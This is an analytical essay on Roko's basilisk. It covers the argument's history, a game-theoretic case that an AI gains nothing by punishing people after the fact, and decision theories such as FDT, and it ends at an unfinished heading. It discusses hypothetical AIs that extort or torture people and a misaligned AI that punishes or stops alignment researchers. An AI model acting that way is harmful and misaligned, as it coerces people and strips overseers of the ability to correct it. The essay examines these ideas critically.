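# Could a future AI punish the people who worked to align it? The argument and how to weigh it

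## The claim that a future AI might punish people, and where it came from

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a future artificial intelligence could have reason to punish people alive today for doing too little to bring it about when they knew it might one day exist. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded a year earlier. Much of its fame comes from the oddity of a supposed threat by an AI that does not exist, sends no message and may arrive long after its victims have died. If the threat works at all, it is because people can foresee what the AI would do.

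A related worry is that people who try to make AI safe might fail, and that the resulting AI might punish them for trying. Popular accounts often mix this worry up with Roko's argument, but the two differ in what the AI is like and in what it would have people do. Judging either requires a few terms from AI research and from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose.

### The terms

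Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with human purposes, but it need not bear people any ill will. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned superintelligence as one that gives human welfare zero weight. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it needs zinc that humans own, so it either buys the zinc or steals it. It may do people great harm in the process, but it gains nothing from their suffering itself and so has no reason to spend resources on causing it.

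The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) has an example in which an agent named Fiona holds a blackmail letter and can either pay $1,000 or refuse. Suppose that exposure would cost her $50,000, and let dollars stand in for utility. If she thinks refusing carries a one in ten chance of exposure, it has an expected cost of $5,000, and paying looks cheaper. If she thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the expected cost falls to $500, and she does better to refuse. This calculation assumes that the letter has already been written, and whether Fiona should reason that way is disputed.

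A threat here means a declared or expected intention to harm someone unless they comply, when carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. This last condition is essential because a blackmailer who would profit from publishing Fiona's secret would have a reason to publish it whether or not she paid.

This is why credibility matters. A threat is credible if the threatener would still have reason to carry it out after the victim ignored it. Once Fiona has refused, publishing her secret gains the blackmailer nothing and may bring in the police, so she has reason to think publication is unlikely. In the zinc model, the humans threaten the AI rather than the reverse. If the AI steals their zinc, they can either do nothing or give up some resources to impose a sanction that gets it back. They therefore have a reason to follow through whenever the zinc is worth more to them than those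 resources.

A threatener who lacks such a reason can try to compensate with a commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one would not otherwise choose when the time comes. The blackmailer might leave the documents with an accomplice who will publish them unless the money arrives, and then become impossible to reach. Victims can bind themselves too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that is not yet being blackmailed and considers modifying itself so that it will refuse all such demands later. According to LessWrong's reference page on the basilisk, an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a costly threat.

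The last concept is causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best effects, counting only what the act causes. It is the standard theory in academic work on the subject. After Fiona refuses, a blackmailer who follows CDT and has not committed himself in advance to publishing will consider only what publishing would now cause. Under rival theories, devised with puzzles such as Newcomb's problem in mind, an agent also considers how other people's predictions of it depend on how it decides. Roko's argument relies on a theory of this kind.

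### Roko's post of 23 July 2010

The post grew out of a complaint about charity. On 22 July, Roko had published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", which argued that people who give heavily to unusual causes suffer for it in their private lives. Their friends find them strange, their partners resent the money and time they give, and the billions of people who might benefit give nothing back. The cause Roko had in mind was reducing existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In that circle, the natural recipient of donations was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to see a safe superintelligence built before an unsafe one.

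The next day's post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", and the basilisk was one part of it. Some of the ideas behind it were older. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, which is sharply critical of LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong had written there in February 2010 about an AI that threatens to simulate its jailer, and in March about "acausal blackmail". Acausal influence works through prediction or similarity between agents rather than through cause and effect. By July, people at the institute were already discussing something like the basilisk among themselves.

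Roko began by supposing that an intelligence explosion goes well and leaves a single superintelligent AI in charge. He also supposed that this AI acts on what Yudkowsky called the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would be benevolent, and it would have strong reason to wish it had arrived sooner, because about 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them.

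A future AI cannot go back in time and make people build it sooner. But if people in 2010 expected such an AI to punish those who had held back, they would have an incentive to give more, which would make that AI, or one like it, more likely to exist and to exist early. An AI that reasoned acausally might treat this as a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes. Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than their entire disposable income. He granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an agent that cares only about total welfare might accept an injustice that increases it.

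The strangest part of the proposal is its choice of victims, which most retellings leave out. Roko's AI would spare people who had never heard of existential risk, because a threat can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. In the passage that *Roko's basilisk* quotes at length, people who ignore the problem get "a world of fun and plenty", while a large fraction of those working to reduce the risk, "say, the least generous half", get a living hell. A donor who gave 40 per cent of her spare income to prevent human extinction would be in danger, while a neighbour who never thought about the matter would be safe.

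Roko thought the danger within the exposed group was greatest for people who had considered this argument, because they could better model the AI's reasoning and an incentive that depends on being foreseen would work better on them. Reading the post could therefore put a reader in a worse position, which is why LessWrong users began calling the idea "Roko's basilisk" in 2011. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988) had already used the word for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. Many writers have likened the idea to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous penalty outweighs the modest burden of belief.

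Roko proposed a way to avoid the punishment, the "trick" of the title. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. So a person could buy a lottery ticket, resolve firmly to give all the winnings to the cause, and count on some version of himself winning and donating the money. That would satisfy the AI for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

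### An argument against building such an AI

According to LessWrong, Roko concluded from his argument that nobody should ever build the kind of AI he described, a powerful one that reasons like a utilitarian on behalf of humanity's extrapolated values, because it would turn out to be bad for those same values. He was criticizing Yudkowsky's informal picture of what an ideal AI should aim at, and he used Yudkowsky's own work in decision theory to do it.

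The discussion under the post supports this reading. One commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to bring in money. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob, and that the institute ought to replace the proposed goal with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (people working to reduce existential risk). He was asking the institute to change the design, not to stop trying to build a benevolent AI.

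LessWrong has an obvious interest in this reading, since the alternative makes the site look like a place where people use frightening stories to extort donations. But the reading seems secure, because RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which does not try to flatter the site, quotes the same request to change the AI's goal and accepts that part of Roko's motive was to expose a flaw in the plan.

However, most people have encountered the opposite version. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a benevolent AI coerces people into building a benevolent AI by threatening to clone them and torture the clones. The Conversation presents the post as a dilemma in which people either help create the AI and guarantee their own obsolescence, or hold back and risk eternal punishment. Albert Burneko, in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), takes the lesson to be that anyone aware of the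 possibility would be wise to work in good faith to bring the AI about. He condemns the argument as an enticement to give up on human choice, and complains that people in the AI industry cannot imagine humanity deciding together not to permit a technology capable of killing everyone. Roko was urging a similar decision, though about one design rather than AI in general.

Part of the confusion arises because Roko's claim was conditional. He said that if people build an AI with these goals and this way of reasoning, it may well punish donors who gave too little. Someone who thinks the AI is inevitable will conclude that he had better donate, while someone who finds the punishment intolerable and thinks people still have a choice will conclude that they should not build it. Both conclusions start from the same claim, so someone who hears only that claim can easily supply the wrong conclusion.

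Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the topic, so for several years the fullest public account was RationalWiki's. Its editors took the argument as promotion for Yudkowsky's programme. The lottery scheme probably reinforced that impression, because telling readers how to satisfy the AI cheaply sounds like advice to satisfy it.

### Punishment for not helping, punishment for aligning, and revenge

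In Roko's argument, the AI punishes people for doing too little to help bring it about. The punishment is meant to get more effort from people who foresee it. Roko's AI is benevolent, so that effort is work on making AI turn out well.

Punishment for aligning reverses the AI's interests, so that a misaligned AI punishes people who tried to align it or prevent it. If alignment researchers succeed, nobody will build the paperclip maker, or its makers will correct its goal before it does much damage. An AI with that goal would therefore have been better off if those researchers had been too frightened to work. The reasoning has the same structure as Roko's and needs the same unusual link between what people foresee and what the AI later does. This AI lacks the moral excuse that Roko gave his, since it would be making paperclips rather than saving lives, but it doesn't need one because it gives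 human welfare no weight.

An AI that takes revenge harms people for what they did to it, or tried to do, without making a threat or a demand and without expecting the harm to achieve anything. One way to tell revenge from the other two is to ask whether the AI would still act if nobody could have foreseen it. A punishment that nobody could foresee cannot have influenced anyone, so the case for it fails. Revenge does not depend on foresight, and could fall on a person who had never heard of Roko or read any decision theory. Whether an AI would be disposed to take revenge depends on how people build and train it, and no argument about acausal incentives can settle that. In Yudkowsky's usage, an "unfriendly" AI is merely one that nobody has shown to preserve human values, and the word does not imply a grudge.

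A researcher deciding whether to spend the next ten years on alignment can't avoid both kinds of punishment, because they call for opposite choices. Roko's AI threatens her if she leaves the field, or if she stays but keeps part of her salary for herself. The misaligned AI threatens her if she stays. Compromise doesn't help either, since a half-hearted alignment researcher has given too little to satisfy Roko's AI and done too much to satisfy the misaligned one.

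Defector combines the two in a single sentence, in which the AI punishes everyone who foresaw it and "either worked to prevent it or refused to participate in its development". A single AI could in principle want both things, but only if it gained from being built and lost from being aligned. Such an AI would want researchers to help build it and leave safety alone. In Roko's scenario, by contrast, the AI is the one that alignment work is meant to produce, so a person who pays for alignment is helping it. What "the basilisk" would have an alignment researcher do therefore depends on which AI is meant, and the argument by itself gives no reason to pick one over another.

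### What the argument needs

For either kind of punishment to give a person a reason to act differently, six premises must all be true. Revenge needs only the first three, but it does not work as a threat. The probability that all six are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so moderate doubt about each premise makes the whole argument unlikely. If each premise has a probability of one half given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 1 in 64. Some months after his post, Roko wrote that the probability he had in mind was small but not very small, "more like 1/500 type numbers". He did not break the figure down, but six premises would produce it if each had a probability of a little over one in three.

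1. Such an AI comes to exist. For Roko's version it has to be immensely powerful, benevolent in its aims and willing to torture people in pursuit of them. Yudkowsky rejected that combination, on the ground that torture and blackmail are themselves contrary to common human values. For punishment for aligning, the AI has to be powerful and misaligned.

2. It can identify and reach the person, or a copy of the person. The AI would need to know who had understood the risk and what they had done about it. If the person has died in the meantime, it would need to reconstruct her mind well enough for the copy's suffering to count as a threat to her.

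3. It has a motive to carry out the punishment. By the time the AI exists, the donors have given or kept their money and the researchers have done their work or left it undone. The AI must have some reason to spend resources on punishing them all the same.

4. The person's choice depends on that motive. She has to be able to tell, at least roughly, an AI that would really punish her from one that would not. If she would act the same way in either case, out of fear or out of indifference, then actually punishing her contributes nothing to the incentive.

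5. Complying is the better response. Giving in has a price, which in Roko's version is every dollar of disposable income. It may also be what makes a person worth threatening in the first place, in which case she would do better to be someone who refuses.

6. No other possible agent demands the opposite, or at least none whose threat carries comparable weight. An AI that punishes alignment work is an obvious candidate, since a researcher who gives up her work to appease it has done exactly what Roko's AI would punish.

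## Why an AI would gain nothing by punishing after the fact

Commenters on LessWrong replied to Roko's post that an AI that already exists would regard torturing people for their past decisions as a waste of resources. Yudkowsky made the same point in a 2014 Reddit comment, reproduced on LessWrong, saying the AI would be spending resources "at no gain to itself". Nothing the AI does can change what the donors gave. A LessWrong moderator still relies on this argument in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, an FAQ for people frightened by the idea.

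The objection applies no matter how likely a superintelligence is, but it assumes that the AI chooses based on what its acts will cause, as causal decision theory recommends. Some rival theories challenge that assumption.

### A game in two steps

Suppose a person decides whether to help bring the AI about sooner, and the AI, once it exists, decides whether to punish her. Helping leaves her 2 points worse off and the AI 5 points better off. Punishment leaves her 10 points worse off and the AI 1 point worse off, because it uses computing power, energy and other resources. Only the order of these numbers matters.

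| The person | The AI | Her payoff | The AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Leaves her alone | −2 | 5 |
| Helps | Punishes her | −12 | 4 |
| Does not help | Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| Does not help | Punishes her | −10 | −1 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last move first and then what the earlier player would do given that move. If she helped, the AI gets 5 by leaving her alone and 4 by punishing her. If she did not help, it gets 0 by leaving her alone and −1 by punishing her. So it leaves her alone in either case. She can work this out too, so she expects −2 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't, and she chooses not to help.

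Another solution looks much like Roko's. Suppose she is convinced that the AI will punish her if, and only if, she fails to help. She would rather lose 2 than 10, so she helps, and the AI collects its 5 without punishing anyone. Neither of them could do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. However, it depends on her belief that the AI would punish her for not helping. That situation never arises, and if it did, the AI would not punish her. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, find the same flaw in a game between a monopolist and a possible rival. The monopolist loses nothing by planning to fight as long as the rival stays out, but once the rival has entered, fighting would be irrational.

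In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a test that excludes equilibria of this kind. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onwards. *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (Selten 1994) calls an equilibrium subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* gives these unreached subgames as the reason for the concept. In the game above, her failure to help begins a subgame in which only the AI has a move, and punishing is not its best move. The equilibrium with the threat therefore fails the test, and the only one that passes is the one in which she does not help and the AI leaves her alone.

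A harsher punishment doesn't change the AI's incentive. If she would lose ten million rather than 10, the AI still compares 0 with −1. Retellings of the basilisk dwell on the severity of the torture, which would affect her choice if she believed the threat but gives her no reason to believe it.

A superintelligence might be able to torture somebody with a negligible share of its resources, but it would still need some benefit to justify using them. Backward induction would fail to rule out punishment only if punishing took no resources at all, and then the AI would be indifferent between punishing and not punishing.

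### Threats and commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling had already examined how anyone makes such a threat believable. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains that someone who would lose by carrying out a threat may still want to bind himself to it, because if the threat works he will never have to carry it out. The essay, which became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), directly influenced Selten. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) points out that in 1964, a year before he introduced subgame perfection, Selten credited Schelling with raising the problem of commitment, which the game theory of the time had assumed away.

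In a later edition of the book, Schelling (1980) prefers "warning" when the speaker would want to act anyway, as when a householder tells a trespasser that he will call the police. An AI that valued punishment for its own sake would be like that householder, so the objection would not apply to it.

Schelling illustrates commitment with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this, but the buyer wants to pay only $16,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. A price of $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works because it changes what the buyer has reason to do, and because the seller can see it before deciding. It can fail if the seller finds the third party and offers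 him a modest sum to release the buyer.

A similar bond would make the AI's threat credible. If the AI stood to lose 3 whenever it let a non-helper go, it would punish her, because punishing her would lose it only 1. She would foresee this and help. Backward induction therefore shows that a threat to punish after the fact is credible only if something commits the threatener to it before the other side acts. Schelling remarks that the best defence against a threat is to perform the act before the other side makes the threat, since there is then "neither incentive nor commitment for retaliation". Anyone who keeps her money, or completes a career in alignment research, before anybody has bound the AI to punish her has used this defence, whether or not she meant to.

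### The AI that won and the AI that was aligned

If Roko's AI tortured someone who kept her money instead of donating it, that would bring back none of the people who died before the AI arrived. Besides using a little electricity, the torture would add to the suffering that a benevolent AI is trying to reduce, and the worse the torture, the worse the result by the AI's own standards. If the people who worked on alignment succeeded, the AI they produced would have this reason not to punish anyone.

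A misaligned AI that can punish anyone has won despite the people who tried to align it. Suppose their work delayed it by two years and left it with a billion fewer paperclips. Hurting them would not recover the time or the paperclips, whereas the humans in the zinc model had a reason to impose their sanction because it recovered the zinc.

The AI would gain something by stopping researchers who can still interfere with it, but it would be removing an obstacle rather than punishing them for past work. It would have the same reason to stop someone who had started the work that morning.

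### Who could bind the AI before it exists?

Roko supposed that the AI might have committed itself in advance, but it could not have made a commitment in 2010 because it did not exist. Once it exists, it can bind itself for the future by rewriting its own code, possibly more firmly than any person could, but this cannot change choices people have already made. Suppose the game gives the AI an extra move on its first day, when it may bind itself to punish those who did not help. It ends up with −1 if it binds itself and 0 if it doesn't.

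An AI's builders could commit it to punishing people before it is finished. Schelling notes that a bargainer can send an agent with instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, provided that the other side can see them. A group raising money for an AI project might likewise announce that the finished system will punish everyone who refused to pay, and write this into the design. Backward induction doesn't rule this out, but it would be difficult in practice, since the group would have to convince people about a design that does not yet exist and that it will presumably revise many times. By the time the system is nearly finished, the money has either come in or it hasn't, so the builders would gain nothing by leaving the punishment in, and they would have to live alongside the machine themselves.

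It is hard to see who would bind an AI to punish people for aligning it. People who make a paperclip maker by mistake don't know they are making one, so they can't bind it to defend its interests. An earlier AI with similar goals might try to bind its successor, but it would need a way to constrain a system more capable than itself. It would also have to let people know what it had done, because a hidden commitment deters nobody. Roko's argument was supposed to work without any message, whereas a commitment made by people or an earlier AI would be ordinary extortion, in which someone announces the threat and the victims can look for evidence that it is real.

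A dominant AI would find it harder to commit itself through outside enforcement. Schelling observes that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". His buyer gets his price because he would owe someone else $5,000 if he paid more, and a government negotiator can refuse a concession because the legislature has forbidden it. Nobody could collect a penalty from a dominant AI against its will, and a penalty it could cancel would not bind it. Its commitment would have to come entirely from how it was built, and its builders would have had to settle that visibly before the donors or researchers made their choices.

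### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

Punishing one person can also benefit the punisher by influencing others. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a private citizen can because it will deal with more accidents in the future and must protect its reputation for going to court. Selten's chain-store paradox concerns whether this reasoning holds up when everyone thinks it through.

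A chain has shops in a series of towns, and in each town one rival decides whether to enter the market. In Kreps and Wilson's version, a rival who stays out gets 0, and the chain gets more than 1. If the rival enters and the chain shares the market peacefully, the rival gets *b*, which is between 0 and 1, and the chain gets 0. If the chain starts a price war instead, the rival gets *b* − 1, which is a loss, and the chain gets −1. So after a rival enters, the chain has the same choice as the AI, between 0 and −1.

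With a single town, the chain shares the market. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* shows by backward induction that it also shares the market when there are twenty towns, although one would expect it to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares whatever has happened elsewhere. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot influence the twentieth, and the chain shares in the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first, so every rival enters and the chain never fights.

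Few people expect a real chain to behave this way, and there is evidence that people do not carry backward induction through so many steps. Selten cites experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. When the players know how many rounds there will be, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is betrayal in every round, yet experienced subjects cooperate until shortly before the end.

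Kreps and Wilson showed that fully rational players would also care about reputation if they had a little doubt about one another. If the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, even a chain that does not enjoy them has a reason to fight early on, because the first time it shares a market, rivals will learn that it does not enjoy fighting and every later one will enter. In their equilibrium, when *n* towns are left, counting its own, a rival stays out if the probability that the chain enjoys fighting is greater than *b* to the power *n*.

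If *b* is one half, the threshold is 1/16 with four towns left and 1/8 with three left. An initial probability of one in ten lies between the two, so the first seventeen of twenty rivals stay out and only the last three are tempted to enter. Even with an initial probability of one in a thousand, the first eleven stay out.

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reach much the same result with a different kind of doubt, and they state what the result depends on. A threat to fight a single entrant is not credible, because once that entrant is in the market, sharing it is normally more profitable than fighting. Fighting is worthwhile only for its effect on later entrants, and a reputation is worth more the more often the firm will be able to use it.

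Reputation is a real exception to the objection, but it does not restore Roko's argument. A reputation influences people who see what happened to others before them, and nobody can watch the AI punish anyone before it exists. Reputation could still give the AI a reason to punish today's researchers as a warning to others. If the chain fights the first rival to enter, that rival suffers to deter later ones. An alignment researcher might suffer in a similar way, even though the AI was not trying to change what she did.

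For that to happen, there must still be someone whose behavior the AI wants to influence. This could be true of an AI that has escaped human control but needs people to run its power stations, or one that competes with other AIs. But punishing its current opponents would set a better example than punishing people who once opposed its creation, since observers mostly want to know what will happen to them for things they might still do. Punishing former alignment researchers would be most useful if others were still doing such work, perhaps on a rival system. The punishment would also have to be public. Schelling points out that a bargainer can stake his reputation only if others learn both what he said and what he did, so secret torture would do nothing for the AI's reputation.

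A dominant AI of the kind Roko described is in the position of the chain in the last town. It has no rivals left to deter, and it could stop anyone who resisted. It might expect to meet other civilizations one day and want them to fear it, but they would have to learn of the punishments, and they might well doubt that the treatment of long-dead donors had any bearing on them. The exception therefore has some force for an AI that is still struggling for power, but very little for one that has already won.

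### Rulers who wish they had tied their hands

Even a dominant AI might later wish that something had bound it. Economists have studied the same problem in governments. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) describes a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know it will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem, with a promise instead of a threat. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone use it, but if inventors had expected that, they would have had less reason to invent.

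This is called time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. It does not depend on bad motives. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no goals conflict. Making the AI benevolent, as Roko did, therefore does not avoid the problem.

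Kydland and Prescott demonstrate the point with two periods. Let *S* be the social objective, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in each period, and *π*₂ the government's policy in the second. Because people anticipate the policy, *x*₁ depends partly on *π*₂. A government that chooses when the second period arrives must take *x*₁ as given, so at its best choice

∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂ + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ = 0.

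A government that could have fixed the policy at the outset would add another term to the left-hand side:

∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂ · (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁).

This extra term is the effect of the expected policy on what people did earlier. In the AI's case, *π*₂ is the punishment and *x*₁ is how much the donors gave, so Roko's incentive lies entirely in the extra term. In the game with numbers, the term corresponds to the 5 that the AI would have gained if the person had been afraid of it. When the AI chooses, *x*₁ is already fixed, so the term drops out and only the loss from punishing remains.

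Governments can sometimes solve the problem by passing a law in advance, such as a ban on building in the flood plain or a statute that grants patents for a fixed number of years. They also have a continuing reason to keep their word, since there will be more inventors to encourage next year. The AI did not exist when the donors made their decisions, so it could not commit itself beforehand, and it does not need anyone to create it a second time. Time inconsistency explains why it might regret being unable to bind itself in 2010, but an agent that considers only what its acts will cause has no reason to behave as if it had.

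LessWrong illustrates this with two agents, Alice and a later agent called Bob. If Alice could read Bob's source code and saw that he followed causal decision theory, she would know that he would not waste resources punishing a single decision she had already made, so he could not blackmail her. Logical decision theories challenge this conclusion because a Bob who followed one might carry out the policy he would have wanted to commit to in advance, even though he never made that commitment.

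## Decision theories on which a later agent can influence an earlier one

Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that punishment comes too late, but he did not think it settled the matter. In the same 2014 comment, reproduced on LessWrong, he pointed out that many theorists reject the standard conclusion that two rational players who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma always betray each other. He argued that if someone treats blackmail in the same way, most of their arguments also count against the objection to Roko. Much of that dispute depends on a puzzle about two boxes.

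### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and *Functional Decision Theory* presents it with the usual dollar amounts. An agent faces a transparent box, A, that contains $1,000, and an opaque box, B, that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right in 99 per cent of such cases has already studied her. He put the million in B if he expected her to take only that box, and left B empty if he expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what is in B.

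Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is right about her, whichever choice she makes. Taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. With *p* at 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000, so she should take only B. The same holds whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss.

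CDT evaluates an act only by what it causes, and B is already full or empty when the agent chooses. Let *q* be the probability that it is full. Taking only B is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so CDT recommends it regardless of the predictor's accuracy. But an agent who reasons this way is easy to predict, so she usually finds B empty and leaves with $1,000.

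In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) recall the traditional taunt against causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem: "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" Causal theorists answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that nobody should become irrational after the rewards have been handed out.

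EDT has a problem too. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives nearly all of them lung cancer. Deciding to smoke would be bad news, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, although abstaining protects nobody. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, now consider this example badly confused because it requires people who don't know their own desires, but they still use it to draw a distinction. If a follower of CDT could bind herself to taking one box before the predictor studied her, she would do it, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, doesn't respond to how she decides.

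### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin. They are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

If *q* is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more. These values are the same as in the CDT calculation for the boxes, so CDT recommends defecting, and each twin gets $1,000. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. EDT recommends cooperating, because an agent who cooperates learns that her twin almost certainly does too.

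Nothing passes between the twins' rooms, so the argument for cooperating would be just as good if one twin decided today and the other in fifty years. According to LessWrong, two agents of the right kind can cooperate across large distances in space or time. Roko's argument needs something similar between a person and an AI, with a threat in place of cooperation.

### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

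Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) to recommend taking one box without also recommending giving up smoking. Its central idea is that an agent's decision is the output of a computation, and that other people may be running the same computation or working out its result. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's answer. It would be a mistake to imagine one giving a different answer while the other, working perfectly, gave the usual one. TDT's defenders think an agent using CDT makes this mistake when she imagines defecting while her exact copy cooperates.

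The cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory (UDT), posted in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains that UDT combines the idea about computations with the idea that an agent should choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation she might face. Yudkowsky and Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT), a more general formulation. All three are logical decision theories.

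The differences are easiest to see in symbols. Write *V* for the value of the outcome, E for its expected value, *x* for what the agent has observed, and *a* for an act. *Functional Decision Theory* has each theory choose the *a* that makes a different quantity as large as possible:

- EDT: E(*V* | ACT = *a*, OBS = *x*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

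Under EDT, the agent supposes she has learned that she does *a*, and revises all her beliefs accordingly. The "do" in the second line, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that she treats her act as fixed at *a* and revises only her beliefs about what the act causes. In the third line, she instead fixes the output of her own decision function, given her probabilities *P*, her map *G* of what depends on what, and her observations *x*. She then revises her beliefs about everything that depends on that output.

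In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows FDT considers each output her decision function could give. If it gives "one box", the predictor, who worked out the function's output in advance, probably filled B, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If it gives "both boxes", the predictor probably left B empty, so her expected payoff is $11,000. She therefore takes one box. She assumes that if her decision were different, an accurate prediction of it would have been different too, which doesn't require her to send a signal into the past. In the smoking case, nothing connects her decision function to the cancer, so her risk is the same whichever output she considers, and she smokes.

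Policies become necessary when both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills B only if he expects the agent to leave A behind when she sees that B is full. If she sees a million dollars in B, EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, because she can already see what is in B and her choice is no longer evidence about it. But people who choose that way rarely see a full box. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings of such people at $11,000, compared with $990,010 for someone with the policy of leaving A behind whenever B is full.

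To get the larger sum, the agent has to assess the whole policy as if she had not yet looked, and then follow it after looking. This is what "updateless" means. FDT's formula does the same thing by treating her observation *x* as an input to the decision function rather than as a fact she holds fixed. When she sees a full box, she knows which of the function's outputs she is choosing, but she still weighs the choice as though the box might have been empty.

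### Costly promises and costly threats

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example makes this behaviour seem less strange. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For him, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once he is safe in the city, he gains nothing by paying, so under CDT he should keep his money. The same is true under EDT, because he already knows that he has been rescued. If he can foresee in the desert that he will reason this way, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him behind.

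Assume the driver is wrong one time in a hundred in either direction. A man who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. One who would not pay has an expected loss of $990,000. Nearly everyone would rather be the first man, including a follower of CDT, who would bind himself in advance to pay if he could. A follower of FDT would pay without being bound, because under FDT agents do what they would have wanted to commit to.

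An agent that keeps to the policies it would have wanted to commit to does not need to have made the commitment earlier. This would answer the difficulty that Roko's AI could not commit itself before it existed. The reasoning is not limited to promises. The hitchhiker pays when paying gains him nothing, because the expectation that he would pay got him something he wanted. An AI could punish people for the same reason, even if doing so left it worse off.

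The one difference is that a promise has to be carried out, at a loss to its maker, when it has worked, and a threat only when it has failed. In the game from the previous section, the AI gains 5 if a person helps and loses 1 if it punishes her. Suppose that nobody would help without the threat, and that a fraction *r* of people help because of it. A policy of punishing everyone else gives the AI an average of 5*r* − (1 − *r*), or 6*r* − 1, per person, while a policy of sparing everyone gives it 0. An updateless AI would therefore prefer to punish if the threat led more than one person in six to help. If only one in ten helped, the AI would lose an average of 0.4 per person by punishing the rest and would do better to spare everyone.

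Unlike an AI that follows CDT, an updateless AI can treat *r* as depending on the policy it is choosing, if people's expectations do depend on that policy.

### Alice and Bob

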